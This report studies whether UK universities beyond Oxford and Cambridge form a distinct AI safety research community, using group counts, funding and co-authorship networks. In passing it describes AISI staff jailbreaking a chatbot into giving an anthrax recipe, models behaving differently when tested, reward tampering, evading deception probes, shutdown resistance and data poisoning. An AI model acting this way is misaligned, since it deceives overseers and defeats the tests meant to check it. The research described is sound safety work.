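# Whether the UK has a distinct academic AI safety community beyond Oxford and Cambridge

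## The question and the tests for an academic community

AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems. The United Kingdom has played a large part in its short public history. The British government hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and announced there a state institute for testing the most powerful models. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI regulation from the think tank GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), calls the country "a global leader in coordinating AI safety efforts". By May 2026 the institute's work was becoming a blueprint for other governments, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

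Some doubt that the lead is secure. *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* (Hersey, 2026) argued that ministers now care more about national control of AI than about its safety. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Rachovitsa, 2025) credited the UK with a significant contribution but also described a sharp turn in its policy.

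Both the praise and the doubts concern a summit, a government body and ministers' policy, so they provide little evidence about universities. Oxford and Cambridge have long had well-known centres for the study of catastrophic risk. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute ran from 2005 to 2024, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk dates from 2012. The UK has well over a hundred other universities, and many employ people whose research could count as AI safety. Rachovitsa herself is a human rights lawyer at Nottingham. It is disputed whether these people form a community of their own or are scattered academics with overlapping interests. The answer matters in practice because a funder can strengthen an existing community but would otherwise have to build one.

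### The bodies involved

The AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, is a research directorate inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It grew out of a 2023 meeting at Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The New York Times put its staff at roughly 100, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and its government backing at £360 million. AISI itself reports more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported.

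AISI tests models before their release, does its own research and gives grants to outside researchers, but it cannot compel a company to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and that AISI regained access only after 17 days. AISI also keeps much of its research private, sharing it with certain agencies and companies, so academics who cannot see it cannot cite or build on it.

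Several companies that build the most capable AI models have offices in London, a short journey from AISI's. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which began in the city. These companies employ safety researchers and control the models that many academics want to study.

Public money for university research comes largely through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), whose Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) covers computer science. The other source is charities, the largest of which in this field is Coefficient Giving, an American funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It recommended £640,000 over two years for a shared London workspace, according to Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI*. Charitable funding on this scale can also depend on events elsewhere. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported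 that the next wave of it depended on two stock-market listings.

### Broad and frontier safety

In the broad sense, AI safety covers almost any serious harm from almost any AI system. An engineer who checks whether a hospital's image classifier fails on scans from a new machine works on AI safety in this sense, and so does a lawyer who studies how states should govern AI.

Frontier AI safety is narrower and concerns the most capable general-purpose models, with two dangers in particular. One is misuse, where a person gets a model to help with something terrible. The New York Times watched four AISI staff send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe for anthrax it had at first refused to give. The other is loss of human control, where a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot easily stop or correct it. AISI's research on whether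 models recognise tests and behave differently during them addresses this second danger, since a model that behaves well only when tested would make every test misleading.

Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers train a model on a measurable stand-in for what they want. A coding model rewarded for passing tests may learn to write good programs or to tamper with the tests, because both earn the reward. Alignment research looks for training methods that produce the intended behaviour and for ways to detect when those methods have failed. It makes up a large part of frontier AI safety, which also includes safeguards against misuse. These can be necessary even when a model does exactly what its user asks.

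The chosen sense of "AI safety" can determine the answer before anyone looks at evidence. In the broad sense, a large UK university probably has several relevant people with little in common. In the frontier sense, there are fewer candidates, and they are more likely to know each other.

### What sociologists mean by a community

Sociologists of science have worked on a version of this problem since the 1960s. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price revived the phrase "invisible college", which members of Robert Boyle's circle had used in the seventeenth century, to describe scientists at different institutions who work as a group by keeping in personal touch, exchanging drafts and meeting. Price then gathered a few younger researchers at Yale to find out whether such groups existed. One of them, the sociologist Diana Crane, wrote in a later memoir that the question was whether scientists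 "form social groups in some meaningful sense of the word" or merely read each other's papers. Crane (1989), in *How Scientists Communicate*, concluded that the early studies had found a distinctive social structure, though she admitted that the data were very limited and that her general model was partly a guess.

Crane's 1972 book *Invisible Colleges* defines an invisible college as "a communication network of a subgroup of researchers within a ...", as quoted in Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*. The term therefore covers only a subgroup who communicate with one another, rather than everyone who works on a topic. Crane studied 102 authors in mathematics and 221 in rural sociology, all in the United States. She used questionnaires as well as publication records because publication records don't capture conversations.

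In a 1969 article in the *American Sociological Review*, Crane reported that scientists picked contacts who had never published in their area as often as contacts who had. Having many outside contacts therefore does not show that a community is missing. She also found that a few highly productive scientists held the network together, because a tie to one of them linked a less productive researcher to many others through influence and communication. So if the people who connect Southampton with Edinburgh all work at Oxford or AISI, a network exists, but the universities outside Oxford and Cambridge do not have one of their own.

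The political scientist Peter Haas added a different idea, the epistemic community, which is a network of professionals whose recognised expertise gives them authority on a policy problem. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992) lists four things that members of an epistemic community share.

- They hold common values, which give them a reason to act.
- They hold common beliefs about what causes the problem and how a policy would change the outcome.
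- They agree on what counts as good evidence.
- They have a common policy enterprise, meaning a set of practices directed at the problem in the conviction that human welfare will benefit.

In frontier AI safety, such a community would consist of people who think preventing severe harm from AI is worth devoting a career to, who broadly agree on how misuse or loss of control could come about, who accept the same kinds of experiment or proof as evidence, and who want governments to act on the results. The members need not come from one discipline. Influence is not enough to qualify. Haas's collection of case studies includes two influential groups, bank regulators and the economists of the Anglo-American postwar settlement, that he classes as only "epistemic-like".

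Haas gives a standard for shared belief, and Crane gives one for contact. A group can satisfy one without the other, since researchers who see each other at every workshop may disagree about whether loss of control is a real danger, and researchers who agree may never have met. The idea of an epistemic community has also seen little use as a measuring tool. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observed that most work using the idea had looked narrowly at groups of scientists, one case at a time.

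### Coherent and distinct

Showing that the UK has a distinct academic AI safety community requires separate evidence that it is coherent and that it is distinct. A community is coherent if its members have ties to each other. It is distinct if an observer can tell the group apart from Oxford and Cambridge, from AISI and from the international field. If British AI safety academics all knew each other through an Oxford seminar, they could be a coherent community but not a distinct one. Isolated specialists with a recognisably different approach from Oxford's could be distinct even if they had no ties to each other.

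A test of whether the community is distinct should compare how often its members write together with how often they would do so by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that UK universities outside Oxford and Cambridge supplied 5% of the world's authors on alignment. If those authors chose co-authors at random, about 5% of their co-authors would come from the same group. A share of 6% would suggest no separate community, and 40% would be strong evidence for one. Shares in between would be harder to interpret, because academics in every field favour nearby colleagues.

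### Five tests

The first test is whether there are people whose main work is AI safety and whose posts, students and publications depend on it. A professor of machine learning who has written one paper on the weaknesses of chatbots does not yet count as a member. The community can be small, since Crane found structure among about a hundred mathematicians.

Ties among researchers are the strongest evidence of a community, because every other sign of one could exist among strangers. Joint papers and repeated meetings are the ties that leave a public record. A stricter version of this test is whether the remaining universities are still connected to each other when Oxford, Cambridge and AISI are removed from the network.

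The next test is whether researchers can count on funding. None of Price, Crane and Haas makes this part of a definition, but it follows from the need for a community to last. An academic who wins a single two-year grant for safety work may go back to an older topic when it ends. Several funders, or one with a standing programme, make it reasonable to build a career on the subject.

A community must also train successors and keep some of them. Crane stressed that social structures in science change continually, although the studies behind her model each covered a single point in time. Where doctoral students go next helps show whether a network will outlive its founders. If nearly all of them leave for AISI or a company, the universities are doing valuable work, but they are training people for other communities.

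The last test, which comes from Haas, is whether researchers share a problem and a name for it. A shared name is easier to observe, but agreement about the problem and what would count as progress on it is better evidence. Researchers may adopt whatever name a funder prefers, and people who call their work trustworthy AI, AI security or AI safety may be working on the same thing.

### Four possible answers

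The evidence could point to one national academic community, for which there is a loose British precedent. In 1974 the sociologist Collins cited J. Gaston's doctoral thesis on Britain's high-energy physicists and a Gaston article subtitled "A Study of a National Invisible College". However, particle physicists have to meet because they depend on a few very large shared machines, whereas AI safety researchers can often work with a laptop and paid access to a model.

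Another answer is that the real community is a London cluster around AISI and the labs, and that universities supply it with people and ideas. Cavanaugh and Camilleri come close to defending this view. They describe an "organic ecosystem" that has grown up around AISI and the Bletchley summit, and they name the think tank GovAI and the firms Apollo Research and Faculty AI as members, but no university. However, their subject is the market for testing and assurance, to which they attribute 12,500 jobs, so the omission is weak evidence about where research happens.

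*Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, by Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, makes a more direct case for London. The founders of LISA, a shared workspace that Open Philanthropy supported, note that London is the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI companies have offices, and that policymakers and researchers there are within half an hour of each other. They think universities alone cannot keep up with the pace of AI, and present centres like theirs as a complement. Their early residents included researchers affiliated with Imperial College London and Edinburgh as well as Oxford and Cambridge, and some residents went on to jobs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI. This is consistent with a cluster fed by universities, but the founders were raising support for a London office, and they also report that universities hired some of the residents.

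There may instead be several separate communities. Engineers who use evidence to argue that a system is safe enough for a stated use, social scientists who study accountability, and computer scientists who study deception in language models could each have their own meetings, funders and standards of proof. Crane found subgroups even within single research areas, which makes this a natural starting assumption.

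Finally, British academics may be the local part of an international community, with no closer ties to each other than to colleagues in Berkeley or Montreal. The LISA announcement gives this some support, since Fox and colleagues plan partnerships with three American centres and expect visitors from the US and Europe. But an international field can still contain a national community. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traced the shared international idea of nuclear arms control to an American epistemic community. A lack of closer ties within Britain would count against a British community.

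Each answer predicts a different pattern on the five tests.

| Test | One national academic community | London cluster fed by universities | Several separate communities | Local part of an international community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Specialists at many universities | Most specialists at AISI, companies and non-profits | Specialists at many universities, on unrelated topics | Small groups much like those abroad |
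| Ties | Dense between universities, even without Oxford, Cambridge and AISI | Mostly through London | Dense within each speciality, thin between them | As strong abroad as at home |
| Money | Lasting UK programmes for the whole field | AISI, companies and charities with a London focus | A separate programme for each speciality | The same funders as in other countries |
| Successors | Universities train and keep them | Universities train them, London hires them | Each speciality keeps its own | They move freely between countries |
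| Problem and name | Common to academics across the UK | Those of AISI and the labs | Different in each speciality | Those of the international field |

A list of research groups does little to separate these answers, because it fits nearly all of them. The London cluster and the international community are the hardest to tell apart, because the cluster's main companies are mostly branches of American firms, and a doctoral graduate who joins Anthropic's London office fits both. Where co-authors work and who employs graduates five years later would be more informative. The answer may also depend on how broadly the term is used. Several separate communities in the broad sense could exist alongside a handful of frontier safety researchers who belong, for practical purposes, to the London cluster.

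## Research groups at UK universities outside Oxford and Cambridge

Whether these universities have enough people for a community depends heavily on who is counted. There are three identifiable groups in frontier AI safety under a strict rule, and at least 13 groups in AI safety of some kind under a loose one.

### A rule for counting

Here, a group is an academic with a university post and at least one other researcher at the same university who works on the same problem. It counts as a frontier AI safety group if its members treat risks from advanced general-purpose models as one of their main subjects, either on their own web page or in their papers from 2025 and 2026. Groups that study the reliability, verification or ethics of AI systems in general count only under the broad rule. Neither total includes doctoral centres, because their supervisors usually belong to a group already.

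This report counts researchers by what they study because the name of an institute is a poor guide. After the Bletchley summit, King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) collected the views of five members of its Institute for AI. Peta Masters suspected the leading developers of exaggerating the dangers to keep control of future decisions, and thought misinformation was the biggest current threat. Raquel Iniesta welcomed the agreement to test advanced models thoroughly before release. Counting the whole institute would include people who reject the framing of AI safety around frontier models. Doctoral students' research varies just as much. At the Safe and Trusted AI CDT, a centre that King's shares with Imperial, Nathalie Kirch studies the internal workings of language models, while Rui Wang builds interpretable models for predicting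 crime in London.

### King's, Bristol and York

At King's College London, Nicola Paoletti leads a small team that looks for signs of deception inside language models. He and Osvaldo Simeone won £300,000 from Open Philanthropy for the work, according to the university's *Project to verify AI models with confidence awarded major grant* (2025). Many existing monitors check a model's output text. Paoletti's team uses latent probes, simple algorithms that analyse the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and can detect a problem before any text appears. An ordinary probe gives a single score for deception without showing how wrong it might be. The team wants probes that give a range with a guaranteed probability of containing the true score.

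The method behind this is conformal prediction. In its simplest form, a researcher runs the probe on, say, 99 examples with known scores, sorts the errors from smallest to largest, and takes the 90th. If that error is 0.2, a new score of 0.7 becomes a range from 0.5 to 0.9, and such ranges will contain the true score at least 90% of the time. But the guarantee depends on new cases being like the original 99, and someone trying to fool the probe will look for cases that aren't. The hard part of the project is keeping the guarantee when people write prompts to evade detection.

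The team has about four people. Simeone is now a visiting professor. Joar Skalse, who finished his doctorate at Oxford in 2025, is a postdoctoral researcher in technical AI safety in Paoletti's department (King's College London, *Joar Skalse*). King's College London (2025) advertised a two-year post on the grant in October 2025. A second notice, *King's College London Jobs* (2026), offered a post on the grant the following March and mentioned a PhD student in the core team. Frontier safety is only part of Paoletti's work. The Safe and Trusted AI CDT also lists a 2026 paper of his on counterfactual inference, which involves working out what would have happened after a different decision. If he left, the group would probably not outlast the grant.

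Bristol's group centres on Laurence Aitchison, who works on the theory of neural networks. In his profile for the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, he wrote that the possibility of existential risk drives his research. Some of that research uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a handful of active features, which researchers can then try to match to recognisable concepts. Aitchison wants to extend the method from isolated circuits to an entire network.

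His group's other approach concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement. A reward model can give a confident score to a kind of answer it has hardly ever seen, and training will then push the language model towards that answer. The Bristol group uses Bayesian statistics to estimate the uncertainty of each score. Suppose one answer scores 8, give or take 0.5, and another scores 9, give or take 4. A system that subtracted the uncertainty would compare 7.5 with 5 and choose the first answer, despite its lower score. Aitchison hopes this will steer models away from situations where they generalise badly, and perhaps flag hostile inputs. It would not help when the reward model is confident but wrong. Aitchison mentions a group without giving its size, so two people is a safe minimum. It has no visible second leader.

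York is the only one of the three with a large institution behind it. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy is a £10 million partnership between the university and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity. According to University of York's *Our team*, its director is John McDermid, who has worked on the safety of computer systems for almost forty years, and its research director is Ibrahim Habli. Most of the centre's work concerns robots and other autonomous systems. It began working on frontier models partly because of outside demand. Habli explained in University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy announces world-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* that people were increasingly asking the centre about systems with frontier AI added to them.

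York's researchers answer such questions with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general form of the argument that considers the whole system around a model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) addresses safety cases for frontier AI specifically, which brings York under the frontier rule. The two papers have nine authors in total, all at York. The centre would survive the departure of either leader, but its frontier work is less secure because Habli is the only author the two papers share.

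### Borderline cases

In May 2026, Imperial College London and the news agency and information company Thomson Reuters formally launched a laboratory with "frontier AI" in its name as a five-year partnership. Imperial's *People* lists six members: the director, Alessandra Russo, two associate directors, two senior researchers and a PhD student. Both associate directors have their main jobs elsewhere, Felix Steffek as a law professor at Cambridge and Jonathan Richard Schwarz as a research head at Thomson Reuters.

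At the launch, Russo asked how to keep meaningful human oversight of increasingly autonomous systems, how to make AI truthful, and how to share its economic gains. The first is clearly a frontier safety question. Langley (2026), in *Imperial and Thomson Reuters mark launch of five-year Frontier AI partnership*, also reported that the partners were developing a language model to compete with the world's best, which is not safety research.

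The laboratory's papers are mostly about measuring models. *Scales++*, a 2025 paper listed in Imperial College London's *Featured publications*, is by Andrew Bean, Nabeel Seedat and two others in the lab. It presents a way to choose a small part of a benchmark, based on the properties of the tasks, so that a tester can see what a model is good at with far fewer questions. A safety tester could use this, but so could a business choosing a customer service chatbot. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, another of the featured papers, is about making test rankings agree with preferences between models and has little to do with alignment in the safety sense. The laboratory could lose its director and continue for the rest of the five years, but losing the company would be a more serious threat.

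The UK AI Security Institute's list of grant projects includes one by Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, Vaishak Belle and Shay Cohen at Edinburgh on how AI agents behave in competitive and cooperative games. Games are useful here because researchers can infer little about how several agents will act together from one agent's good behaviour. Two agents that set prices for rival shops, for example, might learn to cooperate by keeping prices high, which would benefit the shops but leave every customer paying more. The project counts as frontier safety if the researchers are mainly interested in dangerous behaviour by general-purpose models rather than in strategic reasoning. The three academics make a plausible group, and Edinburgh's depth in the subject could help it survive if one of them left, but a single project does not show that they will keep working on safety.

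UCL has people in frontier safety, but it is harder to identify a group. *AI Safety Research Collaborations*, a collaborator's web page, describes work with Robert McCarthy at UCL and two researchers at Cornell. They study what makes a language model resist shutdown. A model might resist because shutdown would stop it finishing its task, or because training has given it a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. If it stopped resisting when told that another system would finish the task, the first explanation would be more likely.

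The collaborators also study emergent misalignment, where training a model on something narrow makes it behave badly in unrelated areas, and they have written a technical report on the side effects of giving a model a particular character. UCL's DARK lab has trained at least one safety researcher, Alexandra Souly, who now tests frontier models at AISI, according to MATS's *Alexandra Souly (Alex)*. Neither fact shows that a UCL academic leads a standing frontier safety group, so the university is a borderline case despite its size. The collaboration is unlikely to continue after McCarthy leaves.

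Researchers at some smaller universities belong to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community*, a membership list for researchers who work on existential risk from AI. Teesside has two members, computer science professor The Anh Han and researcher Adeela Bashir. They come close to the definition of a group, though membership alone does not show that they work together. Paolo Turrini of Warwick and Hong Zhu of Oxford Brookes, which is a separate university from Oxford, are also members. The totals exclude both of their universities because one academic is not a group.

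### How the total changes

The broad rule brings in much larger organisations. EPSRC has put £80 million into nine AI research hubs, and universities outside Oxford and Cambridge lead eight of them, according to Erlangen AI Hub's *EPSRC AI hubs*. Most are about using AI in chemistry, electronics or other fields. Four have aims that fall under broad AI safety:

- Sidharth Jaggi at Bristol leads INFORMED-AI, which uses information theory to make AI more reliable and private.
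- David Barber at UCL leads a hub that aims to make generative models more trustworthy, among other things.
- Sotirios Tsaftaris at Edinburgh leads work on explainable AI for healthcare.
- Rajiv Ranjan at Newcastle leads a hub that protects data and learning from cyberattack when AI runs on devices far from a data centre.

Lancaster qualifies because of its work on AI security. The government asked Nick Race, a professor of networked systems there, to lead a review of research in that field. Edward Austin, the review's lead author, explained in Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research* that security involves more than the model and that systems need protection throughout their lifecycle. An attacker who cannot fool a finished model may still be able to corrupt its training data or break into the server that runs it. A commissioned review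 is weaker evidence of a lasting group than a hub is, though Race's permanent post gives the work some stability. The last group to add is Responsible AI UK, a research consortium led from Southampton.

| Rule | Groups | Universities | Identifiable people | Cases added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, clear cases | 3 | 3 | About 9 | King's, Bristol, York |
| Frontier, with borderline cases | 7 | 7 | About 21 | Imperial, Edinburgh, UCL, Teesside |
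| Broad | At least 13 | 10 | No reliable figure | Four EPSRC hubs, Lancaster, Responsible AI UK |

These are minimum figures from public pages and papers as of early December 2026. The nine people in the clear cases are four at King's, at least two at Bristol and the three who wrote York's frontier paper. The real number is certainly higher, because students and postdocs often don't appear on a group's page for months, and some academics who do frontier work never call it that. A stricter count would exclude Simeone, Steffek and Schwarz from the 21, because they are only visitors at the universities where they appear.

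Nine people who all know each other could still be too few to keep a field going. Even 21 is only about a fifth of the technical staff that AISI reports. Crane's mathematicians were also few, but they belonged to an established discipline, with permanent posts to fill when somebody retired. Among these universities, only York and Imperial have an institution that would clearly outlast its present leader, and only York is a clear frontier case.

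Replacing a leader would also be difficult. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that the field was short of senior people able to supervise junior ones. A university that lost its only frontier safety academic would have to compete with AISI and the companies for the same few senior people.

### Published headcounts

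MATS made the most ambitious attempt to count the field, paying a contractor to map it in the spring of 2026. As he described in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), he spent several weeks trying to find every AI safety organisation, whether in research, policy or training, and to establish or estimate its staff and annual spending, almost entirely from public information. He expected MATS to publish a formal report later that year, but neither the report nor a UK breakdown appears to have been public by early December.

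His notes still help explain why such counts go wrong. One man held senior positions at four of the organisations, largely because he had funded many of them, so simply adding up their staff would have counted him four times. Another organisation devoted an estimated 10% to 25% of its effort to AI and the rest to subjects such as biosecurity and global health. Both problems also arise with university departments. Schwarz could be counted at both Imperial and Thomson Reuters, and Paoletti's time would have to be split between probes and his other research.

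In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety worldwide, about 600 of them on technical research. His tables include David Krueger's group at Cambridge, with 15 people, and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with 25. The only other UK university group listed is Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had already closed.

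Size does not explain the omission, because McAleese lists a group of three at George Washington University. Timing explains some of it, since King's announced its grant only in October 2025 and York's paper on frontier safety cases came out the next year. His method may explain more. He judged each organisation's size from its team page, LinkedIn and published work, and called the result an intuitive guess. He put AISI's technical staff at 50, half of what AISI itself reports. One reader pointed out that his estimates for past years kept rising as he discovered groups that already existed, and suggested that he was missing a third to a half of the field. He would be likely to miss a small team inside a British computer science department.

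The Future of Life Institute's list had 64 faculty members on 23 November 2026, including 11 in the UK. Seven of those were at Oxford or Cambridge, and the other four were at Bristol, Warwick, Teesside and Oxford Brookes. None was at UCL, Imperial, King's, Edinburgh or York. Aitchison is the only person who appears both on the list and in a search of the six universities profiled above, which suggests that the list and the search each miss many people.

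Academics apply to join the list, and the Future of Life Institute offers professors who do so a chance of funding for students and postdocs. The list therefore shows who wanted to be associated with existential safety, or wanted the money, and omits anyone who has never heard of it. Academics can also remain on the list after their research has ended. Samuel Bowman is still listed at New York University, although McAleese recorded his research group there as closed in 2024.

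Publication counts suggest a much larger field. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* found 2,471 English-language articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a UK organisation, or 4% of the world total. The number more than doubled over the period. Thirteen groups could hardly have produced more than 400 articles a year, so the broad total in the table must be far too low. These figures use a wide definition of safety and include Oxford, Cambridge and companies. The Observatory's own *Still a drop in the bucket* describes its numbers as fuzzy estimates.

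No UK university was among the world's ten most productive organisations, the tenth of which had 326 articles. Oxford and Cambridge therefore contributed to at most about a quarter of the UK's articles between them, but they have seven of the 11 British academics on the existential safety list. The list is small and self-selected, and counts of articles and people aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that broad AI safety research is spread across British universities, while the academics who openly identify with frontier AI safety are mostly at Oxford and Cambridge.

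## Joint papers and shared meetings

The small groups at King's, Bristol and York make up a community only if their members interact. Their visible work shows little sign of this, since none of the frontier papers or grants described above involves more than one of the three universities. But these are only a few cases, and a proper test needs a standard for how many ties are enough.

### Measuring ties

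A co-authorship network is a map in which each researcher is a point and a line joins any two who have written a paper together. Researchers who mostly write with people like themselves show homophily, the tendency to work with one's own kind. One way to measure it for a single group is the E–I index, where E is the number of ties that leave the group and I is the number inside it:

(E − I) / (E + I)

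The index runs from −1, when members write only with each other, to +1, when they write only with outsiders.

In an invented example, a field has 1,000 researchers, 40 of whom work at UK universities outside Oxford and Cambridge. These 40 have 60 co-authorship ties, 12 within the group and 48 with outsiders. The index is (48 − 12) / 60 = +0.6, so the group's members co-author mostly with outsiders.

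The 40 members could form 780 pairs among themselves (40 × 39 / 2) and 38,400 pairs with outsiders (40 × 960), so about 2% of the 39,180 possible ties involving a member are internal. If members chose their co-authors at random, about one of their 60 ties would be internal. The actual number is 12, or 20%, which is ten times the share expected by chance.

Both readings are right. The index measures how much of the members' joint work is with outsiders, which is four-fifths. The comparison with chance shows whom members prefer to work with, given how many people they could have worked with. A small group in a large field will nearly always have a positive index because outsiders are so numerous. The comparison with chance is therefore the better test of whether a British community exists, while the index is better for judging whether it could manage without outsiders.

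Even ten times as many internal ties as chance would produce can mislead, because people everywhere write with colleagues at their own university. Suppose the 40 work at ten universities, four at each, and nine of the 12 internal ties are between colleagues at the same university. Only three ties then cross between universities. Random choice would produce about one such tie, and would produce three or more about one time in ten. The group would pass the test with almost no evidence of a national community. The relevant count for the UK is therefore the number of ties between universities, which excludes York's frontier papers because their ties are within one university.

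### The divide between safety and ethics

No published study appears to have made that count for British AI safety researchers. The nearest one, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), instead measured how often AI safety researchers write with AI ethics researchers, who study fairness, accountability and the harm that existing systems do. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for safety and ethics keywords, and used a language model to discard irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers. Their co-authorship network contains the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these.

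They found that 83.1% of ties joined two authors on the same side. The figure was 73.5% for safety authors alone and 68.2% for ethics authors. The overall figure is higher than either group's because a tie between the two sides counts once in the total and once against each group. These percentages are consistent with about 47 of every 100 ties joining two safety authors, 36 joining two ethics authors and 17 joining one of each. Random pairing would put only about 51 of every 100 ties on the same side. Safety authors would score about −0.47 on the E–I index, which indicates a strong preference for ties within their own group.

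However, this calculation does not account for authors who belong to both sides, and 51% of the authors in the network had used the vocabulary of both fields. The headline figure seems to apply to authors who stick to one field, and the divide is probably smaller for everyone else.

The study is a reason to expect at least two communities within broad AI safety in the UK, but it cannot settle whether they exist there. Roytburg and Miller did not sort the authors in their sample by country, and so few are British that the worldwide figure would hardly change whether the two sides in Britain wrote together constantly or never. Also, none of the 12 conferences is devoted to safety engineering, which is York's speciality.

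Roytburg and Miller removed the best-connected authors and measured the network again. The same-side share rose to 85.8% with 100 authors removed and to 90.7% with 400 removed, so a fairly small number of people supplied many of the links across the divide. The same procedure would suit the stricter test of a British network without Oxford, Cambridge and AISI.

The result would need a comparison, though, because most networks depend on a few hubs. The top 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but the figure was still 52.9% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. A British network that weakened without Oxford might weaken just as much without any other equally well-connected university.

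People can also work on the same problem without writing together. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked for such overlap in the text of 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety research. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4, separately, on how seriously it dealt with the other field and how far it combined the two. They found that 95.4% of the papers scored low on both, a category they call disengagement, and only 59 scored high on both.

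Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a low score doesn't show that anyone refused. A paper on the circuits inside a neural network may have no reason to mention fairness. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that both fields study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, so British researchers on the two sides may have more to discuss than their papers suggest. This overlap doesn't show whether they discuss these problems with each other, and the pair left the study of communities to sociologists and anthropologists.

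An earlier review by the same pair, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), supports a broader view of the field. It covers 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, found by searching two academic databases and following up references from 11 influential papers. The most common concern was noise and outliers in data, while the least common was undesirable behaviour, which covers systems that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering, which would put York near the middle of the field and make many British engineers part of it.

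The search terms partly explain that conclusion. Any paper on AI with a form of "robust" in its title or abstract could be included, and many people who make classifiers robust to noise do not consider themselves safety researchers. The search also ended on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, so the review misses nearly everything the British frontier groups have written. The two researchers recorded authors' affiliations but did not compare countries. Their map of the field links words that appear in the same abstract, so it shows which topics are related but not whether the people studying them are connected.

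### British papers and their co-authors

Studies that do sort papers by country mostly count output. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which defines AI safety broadly, credits the UK with 4% of the world's AI safety articles and 6% of the most cited ones, third behind the United States and China. Oxford was among the ten leading organisations for highly cited work in the Observatory's data to 2023, but no British organisation was in the top ten in the data to 2024. The 4% share gives a rough baseline for joint papers, because if British authors picked co-authors at random from the whole field, about one in 25 of those co-authors would be in Britain, including those at Oxford and Cambridge.

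Research on bias in AI provides some evidence of how UK researchers work with colleagues abroad. *Whose fairness?* (2026) counted 183 UK authors on 79 papers. The first author, usually the person who did most of the work, was in the UK on 47 of those papers and in another country on the other 32, or 41%. The equivalent share was 35% for Germany, 15% for China and 13% for the United States. The number of papers cannot explain the UK's high share, since China contributed to only 60 and had a much lower share.

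British bias researchers therefore seem closely tied to colleagues abroad, as they would be if they were the local part of an international community. They could still write papers with each other far more often than chance would predict, as the 40 researchers in the invented example do. The figures also include Oxford and Cambridge, and work on bias is on the ethics side of the divide.

Large joint documents can exaggerate how closely researchers are connected. The first full *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, has 96 authors in Roytburg and Miller's bibliography, including York's John McDermid and Gopal Ramchurn, who heads Responsible AI UK. An ordinary co-authorship network would record 4,560 ties from this report, including one between McDermid and Ramchurn, who could have contributed without ever speaking to each other. A common correction divides each tie by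 the number of co-authors, so this one would count for about a hundredth of a tie from a two-person paper. AISI has a more substantial role in the series, having supplied nine members of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, alongside staff from the Quebec institute Mila.

### AISI's research partners

AISI could be the body that connects British universities, since it publishes often and gives grants to academics. Counting its recent papers' co-authors by employer would test this directly, but no such count appears to have been published. AISI's research summaries seldom list individuals, but they do list organisations, which gives a rougher measure.

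UK AISI's *Blog* lists more than 70 posts from February 2025 to October 2026. The partners named in their titles and short summaries include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, the voice firm ElevenLabs, and public bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre and AISI's American counterpart. None is a university. The closest is the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, which worked with AISI and Anthropic on how attackers might poison a model's training data.

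UK AISI's *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025), which covers the ten papers that AISI took to a major machine learning conference in San Diego in December 2025, again names no university. It credits EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, with joint work on filtering harmful material out of training data. The company Gray Swan AI helped run a contest in which 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break their rules.

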